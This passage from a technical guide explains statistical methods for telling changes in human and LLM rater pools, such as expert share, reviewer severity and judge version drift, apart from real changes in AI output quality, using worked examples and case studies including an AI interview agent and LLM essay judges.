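If neither group's average changes, all the pools lie on this line, and its slope is the group gap. In the running example,

slope = (0.51 − 0.61) / (0.70 − 0.20) = −0.20

The analyst can recover both groups' win rates without knowing who cast any vote. Extending the line to an expert share of zero gives the novices' win rate, 65%, and extending it to one gives the experts', 45%.

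The statistician Leo Goodman proposed this regression in 1953. Its best-known use is in elections, where each precinct reports its vote totals but not how each racial group voted. Zax (2018), in *Sixty Years of Goodman's Identity*, points out that the equation is exact. If the two group averages are constant across areas, two areas are enough to determine both, and every further area falls on the same line. But a line through two pools always fits perfectly, even when the averages have changed, so an analyst needs at least a third pool to see any sign that they changed.

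The recorded share may also be wrong, since a vendor might report last month's roster or count people instead of judgments. Random errors in the share pull the estimated slope toward zero. If their variance is a quarter of the variance of the true shares, a slope of −0.20 shrinks to about −0.16.

### What else changed between the pools

Now suppose the developer also improved the new model over the summer, raising its win rate by five points in both groups. The autumn average is then 56% instead of 51%, and

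slope = (0.56 − 0.61) / (0.70 − 0.20) = −0.10

The analyst would report half the true gap. In general,

slope = group gap + (change from other causes) / (change in expert share)

Dividing by the change in the expert share makes small changes especially misleading. If the expert share had risen only from 20% to 25%, the five-point improvement would have given a slope of −0.20 + 0.05/0.05 = +0.80, and experts would have seemed to strongly favor the new model.

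Other things besides the model version can change along with the mix. Developers often hire specialists to test harder prompts. If both groups like the new model ten points less on the autumn's harder prompts, the slope becomes −0.40, twice the true gap. New instructions can also bias the slope, for example if raters are told to penalise long answers in the same month that the specialists start.

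Raters may also choose their own tasks. If they can skip prompts, as Gemini's contractors could until December 2024, doctors will tend to end up with the medical prompts. The share of raters who are experts then varies by subject, even within a single day.

The raters themselves can change too. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes, as a hypothesis to test, that working conditions may alter what raters notice and reward. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a review of agreement measures, reports that novices become more consistent with feedback and practice. The novices who remain in the autumn may therefore judge differently than they did in the spring.

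### The ecological fallacy

The ecological fallacy is drawing a false conclusion about individuals from figures for groups. William Robinson gave the classic example in 1950, using the 1930 US census. States with more immigrants had lower illiteracy, yet immigrants were more likely to be illiterate than people born in the country. Immigrants tended to settle in states where the native population was more literate.

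*The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference* (Kuriwaki and McCartan, 2026) shows the same problem in the 1968 presidential election. In North Carolina, George Wallace, a segregationist, did best in counties with a larger Black population. Goodman's regression would suggest that Black voters favoured him. But in a survey covering the former Confederate states, only 0.3% of Black voters said they had voted for Wallace. His support came from white voters, and in North Carolina it was strongest among those in counties with more Black residents.

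Goodman's regression gives the right answer if each group's average is unrelated to that group's share of the pool. This condition could easily fail, for example if experts write the guidance in pools they dominate and the novices there start to vote like experts. If this lowered the autumn novices' win rate from 65% to 55%, the pool average would be 48% and the slope would be −0.26.

More data won't fix this. Kuriwaki and McCartan tested several methods on the records of 5.1 million registered voters in North Carolina, where the true answer is public. In reality, 19.5% of white voters and 73.8% of Black voters had registered as Democrats, a gap of 54 points. Gary King's well-known 1997 refinement of Goodman's regression estimated the gap at 72 points. All the methods overestimated the gap, partly because Black voters in heavily Black precincts were more Democratic than Black voters elsewhere.

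Adjusting for precinct traits such as income, age and distance from a city reduced the error by six points. An analyst of rater pools can likewise adjust for subject or model version, but Kuriwaki and McCartan warn that adjustment can remove the variation the method relies on. If every pool that judged the updated model was 70% experts and every earlier pool was 20%, the expert share would not vary among pools that judged the same model version, so comparing only those pools could not show its effect.

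Without assuming constant averages, an analyst can still calculate the range of possible win rates for each group. In the spring, experts cast so few votes that their win rate could be anything from 0% to 100%, while the novices' must be between 51% and 76%. In the autumn, the experts' must be between 30% and 73%, and the novices' could be anything. The ranges are too wide to show which group likes the new model more, but they can rule out some estimates. For example, a regression that put the experts' autumn win rate at 80% would have to be wrong.

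*Monotone Ecological Inference* (Elzayn, Goldin and colleagues, 2025) gets a narrower range from a milder assumption. It starts from two extreme explanations of the same data. In one, each group's average is the same in both pools, which gives Goodman's slope of −20 points. In the other, experts and novices in the same pool have the same average, 61% in the spring and 51% in the autumn. Experts would still average five points less than novices over the two pools combined, because they cast a larger share of their votes in the autumn.

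If the two influences have the same sign, so that experts like the new model less and everyone likes it less in pools with many experts, the true difference over the combined pools lies between −5 and −20 points. This assumption would be reasonable if experts influence their colleagues, but a bad one for the summer update, which raised everyone's win rate as the expert share grew. The range would then be −2.5 to −10 points and would miss the true difference.

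### What linked votes add

Knowing which votes came from experts makes the problem much easier. With 1,000 linked votes in the spring pool, 200 from experts and 800 from novices, the analyst can subtract one group's win rate from the other's. The standard error of the gap, its typical sampling error, is about 0.039, slightly smaller than the 0.044 from comparing two pools of 1,000 unlinked votes each. The summer update can't distort the result, because everyone in the spring pool judged the same version.

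Linked votes from both pools would also show whether either group had changed its mind. Even a small or unrepresentative sample can help check an assumption. Elzayn and colleagues studied vaccination by political party using county totals. They used individual records for about a million people to check that party and local conditions pushed vaccination rates in the same direction, but not to estimate the size of those effects.

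Linking votes doesn't solve the problem of who rates what, so the analyst should compare the two groups on the same items. *Aggregation of Consumer Ratings* (Dai, Jin and colleagues, 2012) did this with 134,730 Yelp reviews of 4,101 restaurants in Seattle. Yelp gives an "elite" badge to prolific reviewers who write high-quality reviews. Fewer than 10% of the reviewers were elite, but they wrote about a third of the reviews.

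Elite reviewers were not significantly harsher or more lenient on average than ordinary reviewers of the same restaurant. They were slightly more precise, with a typical error of 0.93 stars compared with 0.99, so one elite review carries about as much statistical information as 1.12 ordinary ones. On these figures, a higher elite share would make a restaurant's average rating a little more precise but would barely raise or lower it. Elite status is a weak stand-in for expertise, because reviewers earn it by writing many good reviews rather than by knowing about food.

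The Yelp study is not a natural experiment, because reviewers choose where to eat and whether to write about it, and Dai and colleagues had no data on diners who wrote nothing. They also knew only who held the elite badge at the end of the period, so they counted even those reviewers' earliest reviews as elite. Ratings of a given restaurant tended to fall over time. Dai and colleagues could not tell from the data whether the food had got worse or later reviewers were harsher, so they calculated their adjusted ratings under both explanations.

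### Changes that work as experiments

A change in the mix is most informative when its cause has nothing to do with the prompts, the model or the instructions. For example, software in two Florida counties drew the initial pool of about 27 potential jurors at random. Lawyers could then reject some of them, so the make-up of the final jury may depend on the case. *The Impact of Jury Race in Criminal Trials* (Anwar, Bayer and Hjalmarsson, 2010) therefore used the variation in the initial pools to study 712 felony trials.

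| Initial jury pool | Black defendants convicted | White defendants convicted |
|---|---|---|
| No Black members | 81% | 66% |
| At least one Black member | 71% | 73% |

A gap of 15 points disappeared when the pool had at least one Black member. To check that the pools were random, Anwar and colleagues tested whether their racial make-up was related to the defendants' traits or the charges. Only 2 of 48 coefficients were statistically significant at the 5% level, about as many as expected by chance. The check can't rule out a link with unrecorded factors, such as the strength of the evidence, but the random draw makes such a link unlikely.

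Few changes in a pool of raters are that clean. The table lists some candidates, the assumption each one depends on, and a result that would count against that assumption.

| Cause of the change | What has to be true | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment of batches to teams with different expert shares | Chance alone decides which team gets a batch | Prompt lengths, subjects or model versions differ between teams by more than chance would explain |
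| Shift schedules | Shifts with more experts get the same kinds of prompts and similar working conditions | Prompts or time per task differ between shifts |
| An outage at a vendor that supplies experts | The outage changes who votes and nothing else | Scores also change on tasks that only novices ever do |
| A hiring or layoff date | Nothing else that affects votes changes on that date | Scores start moving before the raters change, or a new model or set of instructions arrives the same week |

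Random assignment is the safest option, and a developer can arrange it. Hiring dates are the weakest option because companies choose them for reasons that often also affect the work. The layoffs at xAI in September 2025 changed the team abruptly, but they probably also changed the remaining raters' workload and morale. New specialists may need a few weeks to learn the task, so their first votes may not be typical of experts.

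A developer who controls the schedule can also cancel out a steady trend. Suppose the new model's win rate rises by two points a month in both groups, and the expert share is 20%, 70%, 70% and 20% in successive months. The pool averages are 61%, 53%, 55% and 67%. The two months with few experts average 64% and the other two average 54%, so the estimated slope is the correct −0.20. A sudden change in one month would still distort that estimate.

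### Three ways to use a change in the mix

The simplest method is to have both pools judge the same prompts with the same saved outputs. This removes differences in difficulty and model version, but the analyst still has to assume that the instructions and each group's standards stayed the same. The analyst can check this by including items on which experts and novices are known to agree. A change in the mix shouldn't affect the average score on those items, so if the average changes, something else has changed too. Scores from a fixed machine rater can help show whether the outputs changed.

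Difference-in-differences uses a second set of pools whose mix stayed the same. Suppose the developer hires programmers, which raises the expert share on coding prompts from 20% to 70%, but keeps the same raters for general chat. The summer update again adds five points everywhere.

| Prompts | Spring | Autumn | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, with more experts in autumn | 61% | 56% | −5 points |
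| General chat, with the same mix | 70% | 75% | +5 points |

The change in the coding average was ten points lower than the change in the chat average. Dividing this difference by the 50-point change in share gives −0.10 / 0.50 = −0.20, the true gap. The method allows the two kinds of prompt to start at different levels, but it assumes that their averages would have changed by the same amount without the hiring. If the update added eight points on coding and five on chat, the estimate would be −0.14.

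The analyst can test this assumption by checking whether the two averages moved together in earlier months when neither mix changed. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026), which studies AI models as annotators, similarly warns that comparing groups or periods removes the effect of task design only if that effect is the same in all of them.

An instrumental variable, or instrument, is something that changes the expert share but has no other way of affecting the score. On ordinary days, a manager might call in experts because the prompts are hard, which confounds the mix with difficulty. An outage at the vendor that supplies experts doesn't depend on the prompts. If the expert share averages 70% on normal days and 30% on outage days, and the new model's win rate is 51% and 59%, then

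group gap = (0.59 − 0.51) / (0.30 − 0.70) = −0.20

If the outage also made the remaining raters hurry, and their haste raised the win rate by two points, the estimate would be −0.25. The novice-only tasks in the table above could reveal this side effect.

The jury study shows how even a random instrument can fail. The initial pool would be an invalid instrument for having a Black juror on the final jury because, as Anwar and colleagues explain, a potential juror can affect the verdict without serving. A lawyer who rejects that person has one fewer rejection to use on someone else. A Black juror served in only 40% of the trials whose pool included a Black member, so an analyst who ignored this problem would divide the 17-point change in the conviction gap by 0.40 and attribute an effect of more than 40 points to the jurors who served.

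### How many votes it takes

Even a clean experiment needs a large change in the mix. With 1,000 independent votes, a pool average near 50% or 60% has a standard error of about 0.016, or 1.6 points. The difference between two such averages has a standard error of

√(0.0154² + 0.0158²) ≈ 0.022

To get the standard error of the slope, divide by the change in expert share:

| Change in expert share | Standard error of the slope | 95% range around a slope of −0.20 |
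|---|---|---|
| 50 points | 0.022 / 0.50 ≈ 0.04 | −0.29 to −0.11 |
| 5 points | 0.022 / 0.05 ≈ 0.44 | −1.06 to +0.66 |

The first result is clear enough to act on. The second rules out almost nothing, since the gap between two win rates always lies between −1 and 1. Matching the first result's precision with a five-point change would take 100 times as many votes, or 100,000 per pool. Difference-in-differences also needs more votes, because it adds the sampling errors of two more pools. In the coding example, with 1,000 votes in each of the four pools, the standard error is about 0.06.

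Real votes are also less independent than this calculation assumes. If each rater casts 20 votes, and any two votes from the same rater have a correlation of 0.05, 1,000 votes carry about as much information as 510 independent ones. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* adds that shared working conditions may correlate the errors of different raters. If such conditions typically move a pool's average by two points, the standard error for a 50-point change in share rises from 0.04 to 0.07. Extra votes in the same two pools can't bring it below about 0.06, so the developer would need more pools.

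A literature search found no published RLHF study that estimates the effect of expertise from a natural change in the expert share. The closest work is Jha's comparison of experts and crowdworkers who judged the same items, which doesn't require a change in the mix. Across six models, switching from expert to crowd labels changed a model's win rate by between −2.1 and +2.8 points. A gap of that size between the groups would be smaller than the standard error of about four points in the better case above. Reducing the standard error to one point would take about 20,000 independent votes per pool, even with a 50-point change in the expert share. Because the direction of the effect varied across models, a slope estimated for one model may have the wrong sign for another.

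## Comparing scores across a changing set of reviewers

An analyst who sees only pool averages needs a large change in the mix to learn anything. If the pipeline records who gave each mark, the analyst can compare reviewers more directly. Two reviewers who mark outputs from the same batch are judging the same system, so a steady difference between their averages reflects the reviewers. This difference measures their relative severity rather than their expertise, and the analyst can remove it before comparing batches.

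### State, severity and noise

Suppose that reviewers mark a system's outputs out of 10, with a new batch each season. The usual model treats every mark as a sum:

mark = system's state in that batch + reviewer's severity + noise

The analyst picks one reviewer as the reference and gives that person a severity of zero. A reviewer with a severity of −1 gives one mark less for the same work. Ignoring noise, the change in the average from one batch to the next is

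change in average = change in state + sum over reviewers of (change in share × severity)

The last term is a false change that appears whenever the reviewers' shares of the work shift. This is the composition identity again, applied to individual reviewers instead of experts and novices.

The table gives average marks, without noise, from three reviewers who split each batch equally with whoever else worked on it.

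| Reviewer | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6.0 | – | – |
| Ben | 5.0 | 5.5 | – |
| Chloe | – | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Batch average | 5.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The system improved by a full mark between spring and autumn, although the batch averages suggest that it got worse. Ben marked in both spring and summer, and his average rose by 0.5. Chloe's average rose by another 0.5 between summer and autumn.

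Ana and Chloe never worked on the same batch, but Ben links them. He is one mark stricter than Ana, and Chloe is one mark stricter than he is, so Chloe is two marks stricter than Ana. With Ana as the reference, the false change from spring to autumn is

(−0.5 × 0) + (−0.5 × −1) + (1 × −2) = −1.5

which turns a true gain of 1.0 into an apparent loss of 0.5.

### Why the reviewers must be connected

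Reviewers and batches form a graph, with a line from each reviewer to every batch they marked. If a path along these lines connects every pair of reviewers, the graph is connected, and the analyst can put every batch on one scale.

If Ben had missed the summer batch, Chloe would share no batch with anyone. She could have given 4.5 because she is two marks stricter than Ana and the system had improved to 6.5, or equally because she is as strict as Ana and the system had fallen to 4.5. More marks from the same people on the same batches would not show which explanation is right, although Chloe's marks would still show that the autumn batch was better than the summer one.

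The argument comes from labour economics. Abowd, Kramarz and Margolis (1999), in *High Wage Workers and High Wage Firms*, studied more than a million French workers at over 500,000 employers. A firm with high average pay may pay everyone well, or it may employ people who would earn well anywhere. Workers who change firms help analysts distinguish these explanations, and reviewers who mark several batches serve the same purpose here. If nobody moved between two firms, an analyst can still compare them through a third firm that shared workers with both, as Bonhomme, Lamadon and Manresa (2026) explain in *A Users' Guide to Uncovering Worker and Firm Effects*.

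Abowd, Creecy and Kramarz (2002), in *Computing Person and Firm Effects Using Linked Longitudinal Employer-Employee Data*, use a simple procedure to find the connected groups. They start with one firm, add everyone who worked there, add every firm where those people worked, and repeat until there are no more people or firms to add. Then they start again with a firm that isn't yet in a group. Their French data split into 141,552 groups, but the largest contained 84% of the workers.

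They also prove how many effects an analyst can estimate. Here, that is the number of reviewers plus the number of batches minus the number of connected groups, or 3 + 3 − 1 = 5 in the example. The table contains five reviewer averages, so the model would fit them perfectly even if it were wrong. A sixth average would provide a check. If Ana also marked the autumn batch, the model predicts that her average would be 7.0. A very different figure would mean that someone's severity had changed or that the reviewers had received different kinds of output.

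Long chains of reviewers add error. If each average in the table had a standard error of 0.1, the standard error of the estimated improvement from spring to autumn would be 0.20, because the estimate relies on four averages. If Ana marked both batches herself, the standard error would be 0.14.

Bonhomme and colleagues warn that weak links also make firms look more different than they are. The same applies to reviewers. If true severities have a standard deviation of 0.3 and each estimate has a standard error of 0.4, the estimates will have a standard deviation of about 0.5. A ranking of reviewers by severity would then be mostly noise.

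### A stricter reviewer hides an improvement

Zhang and Esposito applied this method to Zara, an AI agent that conducts live job interviews by voice and video for micro1, a recruitment firm. Reviewers watched 2,611 recordings of real interviews, in 14 batches from late March to late August 2026. They used a nine-part checklist that included latency, speech pacing and conversation structure. The main score is the average of the nine parts, measured in standard deviations (SD) across recordings.

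Three reviewers took part. Reviewer A worked on every batch and was alone until 21 May, when reviewer B joined and took roughly half of each batch from then on. Reviewer C marked 47 recordings in a single batch. A's scores link all the batches, and the estimate of B's severity comes from the nine batches that A and B shared.

In those batches, B scored the agent 0.79 SD lower than A, with a standard error of about 0.05. The batch a recording came from explains only 1.4% of the variation in scores. Adding the reviewer raises this to 16.2%, so scores depended far more on the reviewer than on the fortnight in which the interview took place.

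The raw scores rose by only 0.002 SD a month, but after adjustment for reviewers they rose by 0.102 SD a month, with a standard error of 0.021. Zhang and Esposito also smoothed the adjusted batch scores to reduce sampling noise, and on that measure the agent improved by 0.53 SD between 29 March and 10 August.

Two batches show how the improvement disappeared. A marked the whole of the 9 May batch. On 10 August, B marked 112 of the 260 recordings, or 43%, so the false change was

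0.43 × (−0.79) = −0.34 SD

The adjusted score rose by 0.48 SD between the two batches. Subtracting 0.34 leaves 0.14, which matches the raw rise of 0.13 apart from rounding. The raw averages therefore understate the improvement by about seven-tenths.

### Strict about some things and not others

How much stricter B was than A varied across the checklist. In the same batches, B scored latency 1.40 SD lower than A but conversation structure only 0.13 SD lower. The two largely agreed on frozen video, interruptions, and whether sound and picture were in sync. Zhang and Esposito suggest that reviewers differ most on matters of degree, such as how long a pause is too long, and least on whether an event happened.

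B was more lenient than A on one measure. In the same batches, B flagged critical failures, such as dropped sessions, 2.2 percentage points less often than A.

A single correction for each reviewer can therefore mislead. If the firm added 0.79 SD to all of B's scores, B would still be 0.61 SD below A on latency but would now be 0.66 SD above A on conversation structure. Engineers looking for the agent's weakest point might then work on pauses that only B minded and miss a real problem with conversation structure. Estimating severity separately for each part avoids this, but each estimate is then based on less information.

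### How far to trust the adjusted trend

The method assumes that B was always stricter than A by the same amount, which was not quite true. The gap ranged from 0.53 to 0.90 SD across the nine shared batches, a variation that chance would not readily explain (p = 0.015). The variation had no clear trend, so it probably did little harm to the estimate over five months. Corrected scores for single batches are less reliable. On 1 June the gap was only 0.53 SD and B marked about half the recordings, so correcting for the average gap puts that batch about 0.13 SD above A's own average for it.

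A simple check that doesn't require estimating anyone's severity is to use only the scores from A, who marked throughout. These rose by 0.124 SD a month, which is close to the adjusted trend.

The method also assumes that, within a batch, A and B received equally difficult recordings. Zhang and Esposito could test this only indirectly. A's own trend is not enough to confirm it, because if B had taken the worse calls from 21 May onwards, A would have been left with the better ones, and A's scores would have risen at that point even if the agent had not changed. The largest upward shift in the adjusted scores did come between the batches of 21 May and 1 June. But worse calls should also have led B to flag more critical failures, and B flagged fewer.

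The people being interviewed changed too. Software jobs rose from 17% of interviews in March to 27% in May. Referrals fell from 79% of applicants for jobs posted in April to 44% for jobs posted in August. The recordings contain no information about the job or the candidate, so the researchers could not adjust for either change. If the newer candidates had better internet connections, for example, the agent might have seemed to improve without any work by the engineers.

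Overlap can't reveal a drift that all the reviewers share. If A and B had both become more lenient by 0.1 SD a month, the data would look much the same even if the agent had never improved. Support tickets provide some evidence from outside the reviews. From May to September, tickets about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical issues. This suggests that the agent did improve, but it's weak evidence of how much, since many people who have a bad interview never complain.

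### From severity to expertise

Zhang and Esposito did not set out to measure expertise, and the gap between A and B is not an estimate of it. The scores don't show whether A or B was right about the agent. B may have noticed pauses that A overlooked, or may have been less patient.

Even if B were a certified expert and A a novice, one person from each group would not be enough to estimate the effect of expertise. If severity had a standard deviation of 0.5 SD among people with the same expertise, two people from the same group would typically differ by about 0.5 × √2 = 0.7 SD, so a gap of 0.79 would not be unusual. More recordings would make the estimate of the gap between A and B more precise, but would provide no information about other experts and novices. With 20 reviewers in each group, the standard error of the difference between the groups would be about 0.16 SD, and with 50 it would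 be 0.10.

To estimate the effect of expertise, the firm would need each reviewer's credentials or test results, many reviewers in each group, and random assignment of recordings to reviewers. Subtracting the average novice severity from the average expert severity would then give the gap between the groups for those recordings, whatever its cause.

Testing whether experts are more accurate, and not just stricter, requires gold questions (items with trusted answers). Latency would be a good place to start, because software can measure the pauses in a recording. If B's latency scores matched the measured pauses more closely than A's, B would be the more reliable judge of latency, regardless of which reviewer is stricter.

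### The many-facet Rasch model

Adding and subtracting severities works less well near the ends of a marking scale. A reviewer can't give 11 out of 10, so a strict and a lenient reviewer will both give an excellent output close to full marks. The many-facet Rasch model, which comes from educational testing, deals with this by modelling the probability of each mark. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the standard form, from a 1989 book by John Linacre. In terms of AI outputs, it is

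ln[P(mark k) / P(mark k − 1)] = quality − difficulty − severity − threshold for k

Each output has a quality, each criterion (such as coherence) has a difficulty, and each rater has a severity. The threshold for mark k reflects how hard it is to move up to it from the mark below. Severity has the opposite sign from before, so a strict rater now has a positive value.

In this example, the scale runs from 1 to 3, with thresholds of −1 for mark 2 and +1 for mark 3, and the criterion has a difficulty of zero.

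| Quality of output | Average mark, severity 0 | Average mark, severity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.40 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 2.95 | 2.88 |

The same difference in severity lowers the weaker output's score by 0.4 marks and the stronger one's by less than 0.1. As a system improves, the gap between two reviewers' marks can therefore shrink even though neither reviewer has changed. This could easily happen with an agent like Zara, because more than half of the checklist's parts received full marks in over 90% of recordings.

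Like the simpler model, the Rasch model needs connected raters. Some versions also give each rater separate thresholds, which helps distinguish a strict rater from one who avoids the ends of the scale. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, used such a version on marks that 15 trained raters gave to news summaries in an OpenAI study. The summaries came from 19 sources, most of them language models. T5 had the highest raw average among the language models. After adjustment, two models trained on human feedback overtook both T5 and the summaries written by people.

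Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish attribute the change in ranking to strict and lenient raters, but severity alone probably doesn't explain it. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of any article they worked on, so a strict rater should have lowered every source's scores by a similar amount. The researchers also fitted the model to each source separately because they could not estimate a version covering all of them, so the adjusted scores may not share a common scale. They describe the results as a proof of concept.

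The Rasch model corrects for how strict raters are, but not for differences in what they consider good. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, fitted it to the SummEval ratings and compared the estimated quality of each summary with estimates from seven language models. The correlation was 0.41 with all eight human raters in the fit and 0.69 with only the three experts. The eight-rater fit had already adjusted for each crowdworker's strictness, but the crowd's different standard still influenced the result.

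Severity matters less when raters choose between two outputs, since a strict rater marks both down and the choice stays the same. Other habits can still bias the choice, such as favouring whichever output comes first. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) combines comparisons and graded marks in one model that corrects language-model judges' ratings for severity, position bias and a preference for long answers.

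### A new judge version is a new rater

Many pipelines use language models as judges alongside people or instead of them. When the provider releases a new version, a pipeline may keep recording its scores under the old name. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (August 2026), Sunkavalli tested the effect of this using 12 language models that had marked the same 977 Portuguese practice essays from 0 to 1,000.

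The most lenient of the 12 judges averaged 30 points above the human marks, and the strictest averaged 189 below. Yet all 12 had similar correlations with the human marks, between 0.47 and 0.56. A constant difference in severity doesn't affect correlation, so a developer who chose judges by correlation would not have noticed the 219-point gap.

New versions often marked very differently from the ones they replaced:

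| Old version → new version | Change in average mark |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 → 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 → 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite → Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B → Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

If a school switched its judge from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two years, its average would fall by 133 points even if the students wrote equally well. If people supplied half of the marks, the average would still fall by about 67 points. The direction of the change is also hard to predict, since Sonnet became more lenient with one release and much stricter with the next. These models are older than today's best ones, for which the changes may differ in size.

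As with human raters, a developer can fix this by having the new version mark outputs that the old one has already marked. This costs little and makes the two versions' scores comparable. With 20 shared essays, Sunkavalli could detect each of the four larger changes at least 86% of the time. Detecting the 19-point change took about 100. Marking the same essay repeatedly with one version doesn't help, because the average still reflects that version's severity.

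A developer can compare a new judge with an old version that is no longer available, as long as the developer has kept the old version's marks and the outputs it marked. During the audit, the provider withdrew Sonnet 4 before it had marked the study's English essays. A newer judge can still be compared with it on the Portuguese essays, which it had marked, but nobody can find out how it would have marked the English ones.

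Severity also depends on the instructions. When Sunkavalli asked for one overall mark instead of five separate ones, judges' severity changed by between −0.79 and +0.41 SD of the human marks, depending on the judge. A judge with a new prompt should therefore count as a new rater too. Providers can also change a model without changing its name, so a developer needs to have the judge re-score a fixed set of anchor items on a schedule, not only when a new version is announced. The set should include weak and strong outputs, because the judges' severity varied with essay quality on some of the English essay sets.

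### Assigning the work

Zhang and Esposito recommend keeping at least one rater on every batch, giving part of each batch to two raters, and estimating severity before reporting any trend. Together with the problems described above, this suggests a few rules for a pipeline:

1. Keep two or more long-serving reviewers on every batch. If there is only one, nobody can check whether that person has changed, and the link breaks if they leave.
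2. Assign outputs within a batch at random, so that no reviewer gets the harder ones.
3. Have two reviewers mark some of the same outputs, and store both marks before the reviewers discuss them.
4. Let new reviewers start before the old ones leave. If that is impossible, have the new reviewers mark stored outputs that the old ones marked.
5. Give every judge version and every prompt its own rater code.
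6. Run the grouping procedure on the planned assignments before work begins, while a missing link is still easy to add.

Having reviewers mark the same outputs gives a more precise comparison than having them mark different outputs from the same batch. In the Zara study, scores within a batch had a standard deviation of 0.89 SD. If two reviewers each mark 100 different recordings, the gap between their mean scores has a standard error of about 0.13 SD. If they mark the same 100, and half of the variation comes from the recordings themselves, the standard error is about 0.09 SD, but they cover half as many recordings.

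Shared recordings also accumulate over time, if severity is stable. If a firm has two reviewers share 20 recordings in each fortnightly batch, they will have shared 180 after nine batches, enough to estimate the gap in their severity with a standard error of about 0.07 SD. After a new reviewer's first batch, only 20 recordings are shared and the standard error is about 0.2 SD. The firm should therefore share many more recordings in a new reviewer's first few batches, when a false change is most likely and the severity estimate is least precise.

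## Telling a change in the raters from a change in what they rate

Shared batches let an analyst tell a strict reviewer from a weak batch, as long as each reviewer's severity stays the same. But severity can change as people learn, get tired or receive new instructions. When a pool's average rating changes, the cause may be new raters, the same raters judging differently, or different outputs. To find out which, a developer needs comparisons that hold some of these fixed while the others vary.

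### What gold questions say about the mix

A gold question has a trusted answer, so a pool's accuracy on a fixed set of them doesn't depend on how good the AI's latest outputs are. Suppose that raters with credentials, the experts here, get 90% of the gold questions right and everyone else gets 60%. Then

pool accuracy = 60% + 30% × expert share

An accuracy of 66% implies an expert share of 20%, and 81% implies 70%, as in the spring and autumn pools of the running example. The developer can infer these shares without knowing who gave which answer.

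With 500 independent answers, an accuracy of 66% has a standard error of about 2.1 points. Dividing by 0.30, the gap between expert and novice accuracy, gives a standard error of about 7 points for the expert share. That is precise enough to detect a rise from 20% to 70%, but not one from 20% to 25%. If experts were only ten points more accurate than novices, the standard error would be about 21 points.

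The formula also assumes that each group's accuracy stays the same. Suppose that by winter the pool's accuracy has fallen from 81% back to 66%. The experts may have left, bringing their share back to 20%, or everyone may have stayed but become tired, lowering each rater's accuracy by 15 points. The pool's accuracy is the same in both cases, so the developer has to look at individual raters to tell them apart. The table shows what to expect in each case if every rater answers 20 gold questions.

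| Explanation | Experts' accuracy | Novices' accuracy | Raters with 18 or more right | Raters with 9 or fewer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert share fell to 20% | 90% | 60% | 14% | 10% |
| Everyone got tired, share still 70% | 75% | 45% | 6% | 18% |

Among 300 raters, about 41 would get 18 or more right if the experts had left, and about 19 if everyone were tired. The standard deviation of the raters' true accuracies would do little to distinguish the two cases, because it is 12 points in one and 14 in the other, but the two clusters of raters lie in different places. If the pipeline stores rater codes, it is easier to check whether the people who stayed score as they did before.

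Many teams don't use gold questions. In interviews reported in *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026), eight practitioners said they checked annotation quality by reading through a sample, seven calculated agreement between raters, and only four compared answers with gold labels.

Gold questions can also fail to catch a real change. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) follows individual crowdworkers who each labelled 200 images in a row, with ten attention checks mixed in. One worker's accuracy rose at the start, stayed near perfect for most of the session, dropped in the second half and then partly recovered, but the worker still passed the checks with eight out of ten. Ten checks are too few to catch a pattern like that. If a worker's accuracy fell from 95% to 80% halfway through, the worker would have about a three in four chance of making at most one mistake on the five remaining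 checks. The paper picked its examples because they drifted, so they don't show how common drift is.

A more basic problem is that gold questions test knowledge and attention, so they can miss a change in raters' preferences. Novices who start to prefer longer answers can still name the right footballer every time.

### Anchor items

Anchor items don't need a right answer, because if a pool of raters changes its judgments of an unchanged item, the item can't be the reason. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) tests this idea on language-model judges. A judge scores a stream of outputs and, after every few items, re-scores one from a fixed set that people have already labelled.

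The method detects a change of rater more reliably when it has more anchors and re-scores them more often. When Li replaced one Gemini model with another partway through, most average scores rose by between 0.02 and 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 50 anchors and one anchor re-scored for every 20 items, the method detected the switch in 4 of 60 runs. With 200 anchors and one re-scored for every five items, it detected the switch in all 60 runs on chatbot replies and in 50 of 60 on summaries. The sparser schedule produced about 45 anchor scores after the switch, and the denser one about 180.

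An ordinary significance test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm each time it is run, so checking repeatedly makes a false alarm more likely. When Li reran such a test after every new anchor score, it raised a false alarm on 75% of the chatbot streams in which nothing had changed. Li's alternative works like betting repeatedly that the judge has changed, starting with a stake of 1 and raising an alarm if the stake reaches 100. If the judge has not changed, the stake does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. Li runs ten of these tests, one for each direction of change on each of five criteria, so the total chance of a false alarm is at most 10%, however often the developer checks.

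A shift in the anchors' scores shows that the judge has changed, but not that the outputs stayed the same. If the anchors' scores and the product's scores both trigger alarms close together, Li's rule attributes the change to the judge. In one test where both the judge and the product had changed, the rule with enough anchors identified only the judge's change in all 60 runs. With too few anchors, it attributed 48 of 60 changes to the product when only the judge had changed.

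The method is harder to use with people than with a language model that has no record of earlier calls, because people may remember an item and repeat their old rating. A developer can reduce this problem by keeping a large set of anchors and leaving months between repeats. The correct rating for an anchor can also change over time. An answer about current events that deserved full marks in the spring may be out of date by the autumn, and raters who then mark it down have not become stricter.

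With a human pool, a shift on the anchors may also combine new raters with changed minds. Suppose the expert share rises from 20% to 70%, and new guidance lowers the novices' win rate for the new model on the anchors from 65% to 60%. The pool's win rate drops from 61% to 49.5%. How much of that 11.5-point drop comes from the mix depends on the order of the calculation:

| Order | Due to the mix | Due to novices changing |
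|---|---|---|
| Change the mix first | 0.5 × (45 − 65) = −10 | 0.3 × (60 − 65) = −1.5 |
| Change the novices first | 0.5 × (45 − 60) = −7.5 | 0.8 × (60 − 65) = −4 |

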